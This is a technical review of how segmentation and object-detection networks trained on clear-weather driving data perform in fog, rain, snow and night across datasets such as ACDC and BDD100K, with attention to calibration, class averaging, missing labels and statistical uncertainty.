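Segmentation networks changed quickly after ACDC appeared. Older ones mostly use ResNet, a convolutional network that builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer ones use transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) compared older and newer networks to find out whether the newer ones are more reliable. They trained every network on Cityscapes and scored it on held-out Cityscapes images, on ACDC and on IDD, a dataset collected in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, India. The newer networks were the transformers SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with changes inspired by transformers.

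The mIoU error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. For example, a network that scores 80 on Cityscapes would score 60 on ACDC if its error doubled and 40 if it tripled. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also did well, so the use of transformers can't fully explain the newer networks' smaller increase in error.

SETR and Segmenter were among the best networks on ACDC but not significantly better than the ResNets on Cityscapes. Anyone choosing a network for bad weather by its clear-weather score would have missed their advantage. HRNet's clear-weather score had also been misleading two years earlier, but in a different way.

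Calibration did not improve in the same way. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be correct on 90 percent of the pixels to which it gives 90 percent confidence. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of pixels with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If only 70 percent of the pixels in the 90 percent group are correct, the error for that group is 20 points.

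Calibration error grew about fortyfold from Cityscapes to ACDC for all the networks, new and old, partly because the error on Cityscapes is small. An error of half a point there would grow to 20 points. Still, a car that used confidence thresholds set on clear days would rely far too much on its vision system in bad weather.

The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. De Jorge and colleagues chose the constant using Cityscapes images, and calibration on ACDC remained much worse than on Cityscapes.

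Local temperature scaling, a variant that trains a small extra network to choose a different divisor for each pixel, did better. For some segmentation networks, it gave better calibration on ACDC when trained only on Cityscapes than ordinary temperature scaling did when tuned on ACDC. Adding ACDC and IDD images to its training improved it further but made calibration on Cityscapes worse.

Confidence that is too high overall can still be useful if it is lower on wrong pixels than on correct ones. The newer networks showed this difference less clearly than the ResNets on Cityscapes but more clearly on ACDC. They were also worse at detecting whole images unlike their training data, and the small ResNet-18 was best. This may be partly a side effect of robustness, since a network that handles fog well should be less uncertain in it. But it means that a more robust network can give a weaker warning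 that conditions have changed.

The gap in accuracy had narrowed further by 2024. Brödermann and colleagues trained Mask2Former, a transformer-based network, with Swin-L, a large backbone. A backbone is the part of a network that extracts image features, and it usually comes pretrained on a large general image collection. The network scored 83.7 on Cityscapes and 65.7 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, and 76.3 on ACDC after training on ACDC.

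Mask2Former's score therefore dropped 18.0 points from Cityscapes to ACDC, compared with 45.1 for HRNet. All of the improvement was in the part of the drop due to unfamiliarity, which shrank from 39.7 points to 10.6. The gap left after training on ACDC was 7.4 points, slightly larger than HRNet's 5.4. Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes also scored as high on ACDC as RefineNet did after training on ACDC labels, which reverses the 2021 conclusion that labels mattered more than the choice of network.

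### Large pretrained backbones

Results from 2025 show how far this trend has gone. DINOv2, a backbone developed at Meta, learned its features from a very large collection of images without labels. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) is mainly about models for meteorological data, but it includes a side test in which the large version of DINOv2 trained on Cityscapes and ran on ACDC. All of the backbone's 304 million parameters were free to change during training. Its scores are best read next to those of HRNet:

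| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, trained on Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DINOv2 (large), trained on Cityscapes | 80.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| HRNet, trained on ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

In fog, the network that learned street labels only from clear weather beats the HRNet trained on fog. It trails HRNet by 3 points in rain, 6 in snow and 13 at night. Its average over the four conditions is 69.5, roughly double that of an HRNet trained only on clear weather.

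Other groups try to adjust as little of the backbone as possible, so that training on one clear-weather dataset doesn't erase the general features the backbone already has. *FisherTune* (2025) uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on each parameter, to select which parameters to change. Trained on Cityscapes, it averaged 77.5 on ACDC, higher than HRNet and Mask2Former models trained on ACDC itself.

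A smaller experiment in *FisherTune* shows how much the backbone contributes by itself. It used EVA02, another large pretrained backbone. Training the whole model on Cityscapes gave a score of 68.6 on ACDC. Freezing the backbone and training only the layers after it still gave 62.8, which is 27.5 points above the Cityscapes-trained HRNet, even though the backbone's image features had never been adjusted to driving.

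Combining backbones also seems to help. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) introduces MFuser, which joins DINOv2 to a version of EVA02 trained on paired images and text. After training on Cityscapes, MFuser beat earlier methods in the same ACDC test, including SET, which it beat by 3.8 points in rain.

These numbers are not precise enough to rank the methods across papers, because some papers score on the 2,000 ACDC test images and others on the 406 validation images, and some average over the four conditions while others pool them. *FisherTune* reports a lead of only 2 points over REIN, which also leaves most of the backbone unchanged, so the choice of which parameters to train may not explain the whole 8-point difference from the fully trained DINOv2.

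With such backbones, "trained in clear weather" describes only the labelled street scenes. The images used for pretraining almost certainly include some snow, rain and darkness, so the improvement since 2021 may come from more varied pretraining images as much as from a better design. The distinction hardly matters to a car maker, since the backbone works either way.

How much of the 2021 gap remains depends on the comparison. The same Mask2Former network scores 18.0 points lower in adverse conditions than in clear weather, which is 40 percent of HRNet's 45.1-point gap. The DINOv2 and *FisherTune* averages are 10.9 and 2.9 points below HRNet's old Cityscapes score of 80.4, but these differences understate their gaps because a current network should score higher than 80.4 in clear weather. Night is clearly the largest remaining problem.

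### How much of the drop is weather

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in its camera, cities and choice of scenes, as well as its weather. Testing a Cityscapes-trained network on the labelled normal-condition images in the extended ACDC would most directly separate the effect of weather from these other differences. Comparisons between datasets give a rougher estimate.

Brödermann and colleagues' tests with Mask2Former suggest that a change of dataset lowers scores even when the weather gets better. Their ACDC-trained network scored 70.9 on Cityscapes, 12.8 points below the Cityscapes-trained one. Unfamiliar weather could be part of the reason, because the ACDC-trained network had never trained on clear daytime images. But a fifth of MUSES shows clear daylight, and the MUSES-trained network still scored 73.1 on Cityscapes, 10.6 points below the Cityscapes-trained one. On ACDC, the Cityscapes-trained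 network also scored 10.6 points below the ACDC-trained one.

Some of the MUSES network's deficit comes from training on half as many images as Cityscapes provides. Even so, it seems plausible that changing datasets can lower a score by 10 points, so weather may not explain all of the domain gap that remains in current networks.

Results on BDD100K support the same conclusion. Its images come from the United States, and the ACDC team found fog, night, rain or snow in only 1,346 of the 10,000 with segmentation labels. In *FisherTune*, the fully trained EVA02 network scored 62.1 on BDD100K and 68.6 on ACDC, while the paper's own method scored 67.7 and 77.5. These networks, trained on European streets, therefore did worse on American streets in mostly ordinary conditions than on Swiss streets in bad weather. Errors in BDD100K's labels probably lower its scores, so the size of the difference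 is uncertain.

De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite pattern in older networks. The ResNets lost less performance on IDD than on ACDC, although IDD's Indian streets differ from those in Cityscapes far more than ACDC's Swiss streets do. Weather seems to have caused much of those networks' loss on ACDC, and large backbones may have removed much of that effect.

The cross-condition results are consistent with a mixture of causes. At night, DeepLabv3+ scored 34.2 points higher after training on ACDC's night images than after training on Cityscapes. Training on daytime rain images instead raised the night score by 21.0 points, or 61 percent of that gain. The network may have learned to handle poor contrast in general, or it may have learned the look of Swiss roads and the GoPro's colours. Both explanations are also possible for GCMA, which was adapted to Zurich at night and scored 10.5 points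 above RefineNet in snow.

However, if camera and country explained most of the gain in rain, training on night images should have produced most of it too, because the night images also came from a GoPro in Switzerland. It added only 5.6 points, compared with 23.5 from training on rain images. A network trained only on night images may have become worse at daylight scenes, which would hide some of the benefit, so this comparison doesn't settle the size of the dataset effect.

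The evidence is better for darkness, because the four parts of ACDC were recorded in the same country with the same model of camera. The Cityscapes-trained DINOv2 scored 28.5 points lower at night than in fog, and a new camera or unfamiliar Swiss roads can't explain most of that difference. The HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 9.4 points lower at night than in fog, which suggests that night is harder in itself and that clear-weather training prepares a network badly for it.

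In fog, by contrast, the DINOv2 score of 80.9 is only about 3 points below Mask2Former's score on Cityscapes. Unless the foggy scenes are simpler, fog and the change of camera and country together now lower a strong network's mIoU only slightly. Since mIoU counts pixels, the network could still be missing distant pedestrians, who cover few of them.

MUSES allows a comparison of clear and adverse images from the same camera, but only for a network trained on both. Brödermann and colleagues' camera-only network had a panoptic quality of 49.4 by day and 39.4 at night. By weather, it scored 48.8 in clear conditions, 46.5 in fog, 45.4 in rain and 42.2 in snow. Night scenes make up a third of the clear group and 43 percent of each of the others, so these differences slightly overstate the effect of fog, rain and snow. Even so, fog lowered the score by only 2.3 points, compared with 10 for darkness.

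## Comparing weather and time-of-day groups within BDD100K

The drop in scores from Cityscapes to ACDC reflects changes in camera, country and labelling method as well as weather. Researchers can avoid much of the effect of these other changes by comparing one model's scores across weather or time-of-day groups within a single dataset. BDD100K suits this comparison because it is large and most of its images have tags for weather and time of day.

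### What BDD100K contains

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos, each 40 seconds long. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded them from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. In the frame at the tenth second of each video, annotators drew boxes around objects in ten categories and gave the whole image one tag each for weather, scene and time of day.

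Zhang and colleagues note that a dashcam normally sits behind the windshield. It stays there in all weather, so BDD100K avoids a weakness of ACDC, whose team moved the camera behind the windshield for fog, rain and snow.

The labels of 79,863 images are public. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) gives training and validation figures for each pair of tags, which the counts below combine.

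| Weather tag | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night | Share at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 14,218 | 2,311 | 26,158 | 61% |
| Partly cloudy | 4,900 | 665 | 54 | 1% |
| Overcast | 8,590 | 1,329 | 90 | 1% |
| Rainy | 2,918 | 383 | 2,494 | 43% |
| Snowy | 3,284 | 510 | 2,522 | 40% |
| Foggy | 53 | 16 | 74 | 52% |
| No weather tag | 8,023 | 591 | 508 | 5% |

The supplement to the conference version of *BDD100K* (2020), which also covers the test images, lists 39,986 night images, or 40 percent of the total, but only 181 foggy ones.

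The segmentation set has a different imbalance, with too few night images for a good comparison. Among its 10,000 images, Sakaridis and colleagues found 765 with snow, 345 at night, 213 with rain and 23 with fog. Yu and colleagues describe the clips as a random sample of the whole collection, but a random sample would contain about 4,000 night images. Sakaridis and colleagues also object that the annotators labelled adverse images the same way as normal ones, which led to severe errors. The detection set is therefore better for comparing groups.

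### Day and night

Yu and colleagues trained three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, each on 30,000 images. One used daytime images, one used non-daytime images and one used a random mix. The non-daytime images were mostly taken at night, with about 15 percent taken at dawn or dusk. The scores are AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on daytime | Tested on non-daytime |
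|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime detector scored 7.0 points lower on non-daytime images, a relative drop of 23 percent. The relative drop was largest for small objects, whose AP fell 36 percent, from 16.4 to 10.5. The AP of large objects fell 19 percent, from 50.7 to 41.3. The daytime images include rain and snow as well as clear weather.

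On the same non-daytime images, the other two detectors scored 1.7 and 2.4 points higher than the daytime one. These gaps are a fairly reliable estimate of how much a detector loses by not training on night images. All three detectors were tested on the same streets, traffic and labels, so differences in these between the day and night groups can't have caused the gaps. Such differences may have caused some of the remaining drop of about 5 points, which comes from comparing scores on different images.

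The loss from unfamiliarity is small compared with the 34.2 points that DeepLabv3+ gained at night by training on ACDC's night images instead of Cityscapes. The tasks and measures differ, but the training data probably matter too. BDD100K's daytime images come from thousands of cars in many kinds of weather, and Yu and colleagues used ten times as many of them as there are images in the Cityscapes training set.

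Daytime training also transferred to night better than the reverse. The non-daytime detector trailed the daytime one by 4.7 points on daytime images, while the daytime detector trailed by only 1.7 points on non-daytime images. This may be because night images contain fewer labelled objects. In the city-street images that Becker and colleagues used for training, an average daytime image has 11.9 labelled vehicles and 2.9 people, compared with 9.9 and 1.0 at night, so 30,000 night images provide fewer examples to learn from than the same number of daytime images.

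### Rain, snow and fog

Scores differ much less between weather tags than between times of day. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested GLIP-T, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt, before and after training it on BDD100K images from all weathers. Its earlier training used only large general image collections, which probably include some bad weather. The scores are AP50, and the image counts assume that each group contains every validation image with its tag.

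| Weather tag | Validation images | Before BDD100K training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly cloudy | 738 | 43.4 | 71.3 |
| Overcast | 1,239 | 47.4 | 77.4 |
| Rainy | 738 | 41.7 | 71.0 |
| Snowy | 769 | 43.7 | 72.7 |
| Foggy | 13 | 46.6 | 69.5 |

After training, the rainy group was 0.3 points below the partly cloudy group, and the snowy group was 1.4 points above it. The overcast group was 6.1 points above the partly cloudy group, although nearly all images in both show dry scenes outside night hours. Softer light may help, as Cordts and colleagues suspected for Cityscapes. A 6-point difference between two groups of rainless images makes small differences between rain and dry weather hard to interpret.

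The table has no clear-weather group, the natural reference, and the score on all images together is a poor substitute. GLIP-T's overall score was 31.4 before training and 66.4 after, lower than on any of the five groups. For the overall score before training to be that low, clear and untagged images would have to score only about 24. That seems too low even for a mostly dark group, since the rainy and snowy groups also contain many night images and scored above 31.4.

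Becker and colleagues separated weather from time of day. They ran a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, trained on COCO's everyday photographs, not on BDD100K. For each group, they recorded how its precision, recall and false alarms for vehicles changed with the confidence threshold, and measured the distance between these curves and those for clear daytime images. Curves from the training and validation images of the same group differed by up to 0.44, so distances from clear daytime smaller than that may be noise.

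By day, the distance was 0.41 for overcast weather, 0.42 for snow and 0.50 for rain, all close to the noise level. At night, it was 1.88 in clear weather, 1.77 in snow and 2.36 in rain. Daytime rain and snow stood out slightly only for large vehicles, at 0.93 and 0.95 against a noise level of 0.82. The weather comparison was exploratory, and the distance does not measure how many AP points the detector lost. But like the GLIP-T scores, the distances indicate that a rainy tag by itself means little for daytime detection.

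Lowering the confidence threshold reversed little of the night effect. Becker and colleagues chose a separate threshold for clear nights, which raised the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, by only 0.014. Most of the vehicles that the detector misses at night evidently don't have confidence scores just below the usual threshold.

These small effects of rain are consistent with the large drops on ACDC, because ACDC's rain images come only from stretches with intense rain, while BDD100K contains whatever rain its drivers met. BDD100K is therefore closer to ordinary wet driving and probably understates the effect of a downpour.

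Some results reported for BDD100K don't use its real rain or fog. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark by Wu and Deng that uses real clear-day and clear-night images from BDD100K. Its rainy images are renderings based on BDD100K, and its foggy images come from other datasets, including Foggy Cityscapes, which has synthetic fog. The finding in *CD-FKD* (2026) that rainy nights are the hardest condition on this benchmark therefore applies to rendered rain.

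### Differences in time, place and traffic

The weather groups in BDD100K contain different shares of daytime images. A detector that Yu and colleagues trained on a random mix of images scored 29.5 on daytime images and 26.0 on the rest. If weather had no effect and each group's score were a simple average over its images, this detector would score 27.2 on the clear group, two thirds of which is non-daytime, 27.8 on the rainy group and 29.0 on the overcast group. Rain would appear to help slightly. Comparing clear and rainy images without separating them by time of day therefore hides part of any harm that rain does.

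The same problem may affect an analysis of GLIP-T's internal features. Pathak and colleagues found that partly cloudy and overcast images formed clusters apart from the rest, while rainy and snowy images hardly did. They took this to mean that cloud degrades the features more than rain or snow does, and chose synthetic turbulence and motion blur to imitate the two patterns. But the cloudy groups contain almost no night images, while about half the images in the rest of the dataset were taken at night, so the clusters may reflect daylight rather than cloud.

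Location also affects these comparisons. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a detector trained on city streets scored 29.5 on city streets and 26.5 elsewhere. Becker and colleagues measured a distance of 1.14 between city streets and highways by day, more than twice the distance between clear and rainy days. Residential streets make up 15 percent of the daytime training images and 6 percent of the nighttime ones. Snow images presumably come more often from New York than from the San Francisco Bay Area, so comparing snow with clear weather partly compares the two regions.

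The direction of this bias depends on the traffic. If rain empties the pavements, a detector has fewer small, overlapping pedestrians to find, and rain looks less harmful than it is. If wet days bring traffic jams, cars hide one another and rain looks more harmful than it is. Comparing only daytime images of city streets removes part of the problem but leaves fewer images in each group.

Researchers use the same design with the rain and night scenes of nuScenes and Waymo Open, two driving datasets with camera and lidar data. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues noted that both had object boxes but no pixel-level class labels, so the comparisons suited detection rather than segmentation. Location is a concern there too, because nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, where traffic drives on opposite sides of the road. A rain or night group drawn mainly from one city would differ from the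 rest in much more than visibility.

### Coarse and mistaken tags

BDD100K's weather tags don't record severity. Drizzle and a cloudburst both count as rainy, and light mist can share a group with dense fog, so a group's average understates the effect of its worst conditions.

Wrong tags usually shrink the measured differences between groups. Suppose a detector scores 50 on dry images and 40 on rainy ones, but a fifth of the images tagged as rainy are dry. The rainy group would then score about 42, and the apparent drop would be 8 points instead of 10. But if annotators use the rainy tag only when the rain is obvious, the group contains too much heavy rain, and the drop looks larger than it is on a typical rainy drive.

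Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict the tags, and its average accuracy was only 50 to 60 percent. This suggests that some categories are hard to tell apart. For example, the boundary between partly cloudy and overcast depends partly on judgement. The result doesn't show how often the tags are wrong, because the network makes mistakes of its own and had very few foggy images to learn from.

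### Objects that annotators can't see

BDD100K has no matched daytime images to help annotators label its night images. If an annotator can't see an object, it gets no box, and a detector isn't penalized for missing it.

Suppose a dark street contains ten cars and the annotator labels only the seven they can see. The detector finds six of those seven and one of the other three. Its true recall is 7/10, or 70 percent, but its measured recall is 6/7, or 86 percent. All seven of its boxes are correct, but the one without a matching label counts as a false alarm, so its measured precision is 86 percent instead of 100.

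The net bias depends on whether the detector finds more objects than the annotator did. Detectors and people usually have trouble with the same dark objects, so missing labels probably inflate the detector's score at night and make the drop from day to night look too small. A detector trained on night images can also learn to ignore the kinds of object that annotators miss, which would raise its score without making a car any safer.

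The heights of the labelled objects are weak evidence that such omissions occur. Becker and colleagues halved the width and height of their training images for the detector, then grouped the labelled objects by height. On city streets, people less than 32 pixels tall make up 63 percent of the labelled people by day and 57 percent at night. On residential streets, the share falls from 63 to 45 percent, though the night group contains only 249 people. For vehicles on city streets, the share is 70 percent both by day and at night. Annotators may be missing distant pedestrians in the dark while still noticing cars by their lamps. But fewer people walk at night, and perhaps in different places, so the counts aren't enough to tell how many labels are missing.

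The effect can be large. In MUSES, replacing labels made from the image alone with fuller ones lowered the network's panoptic quality by 11 points. That figure covers several conditions and a different task, so it can't be used to correct the BDD100K results, but it is larger than the 7-point drop from day to night.

### How uncertain a small fog group is

A score from a few foggy images can be far from the detector's true performance in fog. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Faster R-CNN found 17 of the 23 buses in the fog images, a recall of 74 percent, compared with 58 percent of the 754 buses in clear BDD100K images. The higher recall in fog may be due to chance, since the fog sample has so few buses.

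The Wilson interval is a standard 95 percent confidence interval for a proportion and works reasonably well for small groups. With p for the measured recall, n for the number of objects and z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 17/23 and n = 23, the centre is 0.705 and the half-width is 0.170, so the interval runs from 54 to 87 percent. The clear-weather recall of 58 percent lies inside this interval, so the test can't show whether fog raises recall, has no effect or lowers it slightly.

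Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats the buses as independent. Objects in one image share fog, lighting and camera, so a detector tends to find or miss many of them together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of objects by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of objects per image and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes.

The 13 foggy images in BDD100K's validation set might contain 130 vehicles, at ten per image. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 130 vehicles give about as much information as 46 independent ones. A measured recall of 70 percent would then be uncertain by about 13 points either way, compared with 8 points if the vehicles were independent. BDD100K averages only 1.2 pedestrians per image, so 13 images would contain about 16, and a recall of 70 percent would be uncertain by more than 20 points either way.

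## Object detectors trained on clear days and tested on other datasets' bad weather

*Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) reports that only 0.2 percent of BDD100K's images show fog, so a test in fog needs another dataset. Researchers can train a detector on BDD100K's clear-day images and test it on ACDC, but then the camera and the country change along with the weather.

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, scored them on 3,563 more, and then ran them without adaptation on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. They kept only the car, bus, truck and person classes. Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which predict boxes in a single pass over the image: the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and DETR, which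 is built on a transformer.

The table gives each detector's mAP50 on clear BDD100K images and its relative drop, in percent, in each ACDC condition.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

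Night was by far the worst condition for every detector, and fog did almost no harm. Some of the reported drops of zero are improvements, because the study's formula replaces negative drops with zero. Faster R-CNN, for example, scored 60.0 in fog, 7 percent higher than on clear days.

### How class averaging enlarges the drop at night

mAP50 gives each of the four classes a quarter of the score, however few objects it has. The night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks therefore make up less than 3 percent of the objects and half of the score.

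AP50 also fell furthest for buses and trucks. For YOLO11m, it went from 83.1 to 65.2 for cars, from 63.9 to 41.8 for people, from 62.3 to 13.9 for buses and from 63.4 to 5.7 for trucks. The unweighted average of the four classes fell from 68.2 to 31.7, which is the 54 percent drop in the table. The 79 buses and trucks account for almost three quarters of that drop.

Weighting each class by its number of objects in the night images, with the same detector and boxes, gives a clear-weather average of (2,000 × 83.1 + 829 × 63.9 + 57 × 62.3 + 22 × 63.4)/2,908, or 77.1. The night average becomes 57.0, so the drop is 26 percent, about half the published figure.

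The same arithmetic changes the other conditions too. These are relative drops for YOLO11m, in percent:

| What the drop covers | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes weighted equally | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Classes weighted by their ACDC counts | 1 | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| Cars only | 1 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| People only | 10 | 24 | 10 | 35 |

Rain and snow look equally harmful when all classes are weighted equally. When classes are weighted by object count, detection performance drops more than twice as much in rain as in snow, because car detection didn't get worse in snow.

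Weighting each class by its number of objects also has a fault. Cars make up 69 to 76 percent of the objects in each condition, so the average is close to a score for cars and hides failures to detect people, who matter most in a collision. Equal weights at least stop cars from dominating. Separate figures for cars and people are more informative than either average, and both classes have hundreds of examples in every condition.

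AP also falls when a class becomes rarer, even if the detector behaves exactly as before, because there are fewer objects to find but just as many false alarms. This particularly affects trucks, which number 62 per 100 images in the clear BDD100K test images and fewer than 5 per 100 in ACDC's night images.

Per 100 clear images, Faster R-CNN found 35 trucks and drew about 46 false truck boxes. Per 100 night images, it found about 2 trucks and drew about 24 false boxes. Correct detections fell much more than false ones, so its precision for trucks fell from 43 to 7 percent. Its AP50 for trucks fell 73 percent, from 47.9 to 13.1.

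Faster R-CNN's recall gives much weaker evidence of harm. It found 9 of the 22 trucks at night, or 41 percent, compared with 56 percent on clear days. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 23 to 61 percent, so the lower recall could be due to chance. YOLO11m does seem worse at finding trucks at night, though the sample is too small to show how much worse. It found only 5 of the 22, and the interval of 10 to 43 percent lies below its clear-weather recall of 59 percent.

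Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to bad weather. The evidence for this is stronger in rain than in fog or at night, since the rain set contains 200 buses. Faster R-CNN found 40 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of buses on clear days. Swiss buses may also look unfamiliar to a detector trained on American ones, which would lower its score in any weather.

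The reweighted drop at night is close to the 23 percent that Yu and colleagues' daytime detector lost on non-daytime images within BDD100K. Their score averages ten classes and uses stricter overlap thresholds, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, a loss of about a quarter seems a more reasonable estimate for typical traffic at night than one of more than half.

### Why fog appears harmless

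The drop in fog is the difference between the detector's performance on clear American roads and on foggy Swiss ones. If the Swiss scenes are otherwise easier, that can offset the harm done by fog.

There are signs that the other datasets' bad-weather images are easier in ways unrelated to weather. A clear BDD100K test image contains 11 labelled cars on average, and a foggy ACDC image contains about 4, so fewer cars hide one another. Faster R-CNN's AP50 for trucks rose from 47.9 on the clear images to 60.9 on the foggy ones. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to find, and with 401 trucks in the foggy images, the rise is too large to be chance. Some of the rise occurred because trucks are more common in the foggy images, but the detector also found a larger share of them, 67 percent compared with 56 percent in the clear images.

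If YOLO11m would score 75 on ACDC's fog routes on a clear day, then its score of 69 in fog is an 8 percent drop caused by weather. Compared with its score of 68 on BDD100K, however, the 69 looks like a slight improvement.

Running the five detectors on ACDC's labelled normal-condition images would supply the missing clear-weather score, and it would need no new training or labelling.

The average also doesn't show that all five detectors scored between 9 and 13 percent lower on people in fog than on clear days. In YOLO11m's average, a gain of 7 points on buses offset a loss of 6.5 points on people. The gain is based on only 23 buses, while the fog images contain 238 people. YOLO11m's average over the three classes other than buses is 2 percent lower in fog than on clear days.

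Labels may hide more of the harm, since a detector loses nothing by missing a distant pedestrian whom ACDC's annotators couldn't see either.

### The rain images and the weak DETR baseline

The rain results have a further problem, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images and ACDC has only 1,000. ACDC's test labels are private, so only 2,006 of its adverse-condition images have public labels, or about 500 per condition. The study's 490 fog, 496 snow and 487 night images fit this well if the team dropped images without any of the four classes, but its rain set is more than three times too large.

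The extra images could be duplicates, images from other conditions or some of the labelled normal-condition images. Duplicates would not change the result much, but they would make it look more precise than it is. Clear images would shrink the measured drop, and night images would enlarge it. The rain column is therefore less reliable than the others, as is the ranking of rain against snow.

DETR's results are weak evidence about how transformers perform in bad weather, because the detector was already poor on clear images, where it scored 28.0 against YOLO11m's 68.2. It found 76 percent of the cars in those images, about as many as YOLO11m, but its AP50 for cars was only 38.9, so it must have ranked many false boxes above correct ones. All five detectors trained for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and learning rate, and these settings may have suited DETR badly. Each detector was also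 trained only once, so differences of a few points between them could change in a second run with another random seed.

The study measures robustness by dividing a detector's average score over the four ACDC conditions by its clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN ranks first on this index with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75. But YOLO11m scored higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition: 68.8 to 60.0 in fog, 51.7 to 45.2 in rain, 51.6 to 47.0 in snow and 31.7 to 27.8 at night. Faster R-CNN has the higher index because its clear-weather score was lower.

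### Confidence scores and missed objects

Average precision (AP) depends on how a detector's boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. Suppose a detector finds all four cars in an image, with confidences of 90, 80, 60 and 50 percent, and draws one false box at 30 percent. The correct boxes all rank above the false one, so AP is 100. If fog halves every confidence, the order is unchanged and AP is still 100, but a driving system that discards boxes below 40 percent now reports two cars instead of four.

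Mahin and colleagues measured calibration, which depends on the confidence values. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 points for the YOLO detectors on clear images and 1 to 2 points in bad weather. In bad weather, the gap rose from 20 points to between 24 and 28 for Faster R-CNN, and from 44 to between 53 and 58 for DETR. The researchers infer that YOLO's confidence stays reliable when the weather changes.

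That conclusion may be due in large part to worthless boxes, because YOLO detectors can return very many boxes with almost no confidence. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1 percent and got 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K images, or 153 per image. By comparison, the clear test images in the study by Mahin and colleagues contain about 13 labelled objects each.

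Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes with 1 percent confidence, of which 9 are correct, and 100 boxes with 80 percent confidence, of which 60 are correct. The first group has no calibration error and makes up 90 percent of the boxes, so the total error is only 2 points, even though the detector is overconfident by 20 points on the boxes a car would act on. If Mahin and colleagues' evaluation included boxes like these, errors of 1 to 2 points are weak evidence of good calibration. The calculation also leaves out objects that have no box, so a detector can miss more objects in bad weather while its calibration error falls, as happened with YOLO at night.

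Taylor and colleagues measured how many objects a detector missed in each image. They used YOLOv8x, a large YOLO detector trained on COCO, and changed only its confidence threshold. One of their test sets was 889 images, 256 of them with fog, from DAWN, a small collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. For each image, they calculated the share of labelled objects with no matching box above the threshold, then averaged over the images. They matched boxes by broad groups such as vehicles and people, so a car detected as a truck didn't count as a miss.

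Their aim was to miss no more than 20 percent. For this they used conformal risk control, a statistical method that picks the highest threshold τ satisfying:

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. The second term adds a safety margin by counting one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything. Half of the fog images were used for calibration, so n is 128 and R(τ) can be at most 19.4 percent. The method guarantees that the expected share of objects missed in a new image is at most 20 percent if the new image comes from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images.

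With a single threshold for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog, above the 20 percent limit. The miss rate in fog exceeded that limit in 98 percent of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed about 19 percent of objects in every condition and raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image.

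Fog was the condition where DAWN's common threshold failed, but it was the mildest condition in the ACDC test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different images, detectors and measures. But a detector can maintain its AP in fog while missing more objects at the threshold in use.

A second result from DAWN suggests that this does happen. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K to estimate the probability that a detector's box contains a real object. In DAWN's fog, 17 percent of the detector's low-confidence boxes with estimates near 9 percent contained real objects. That is about twice the share expected from BDD100K, though the change of dataset could explain part of the difference.

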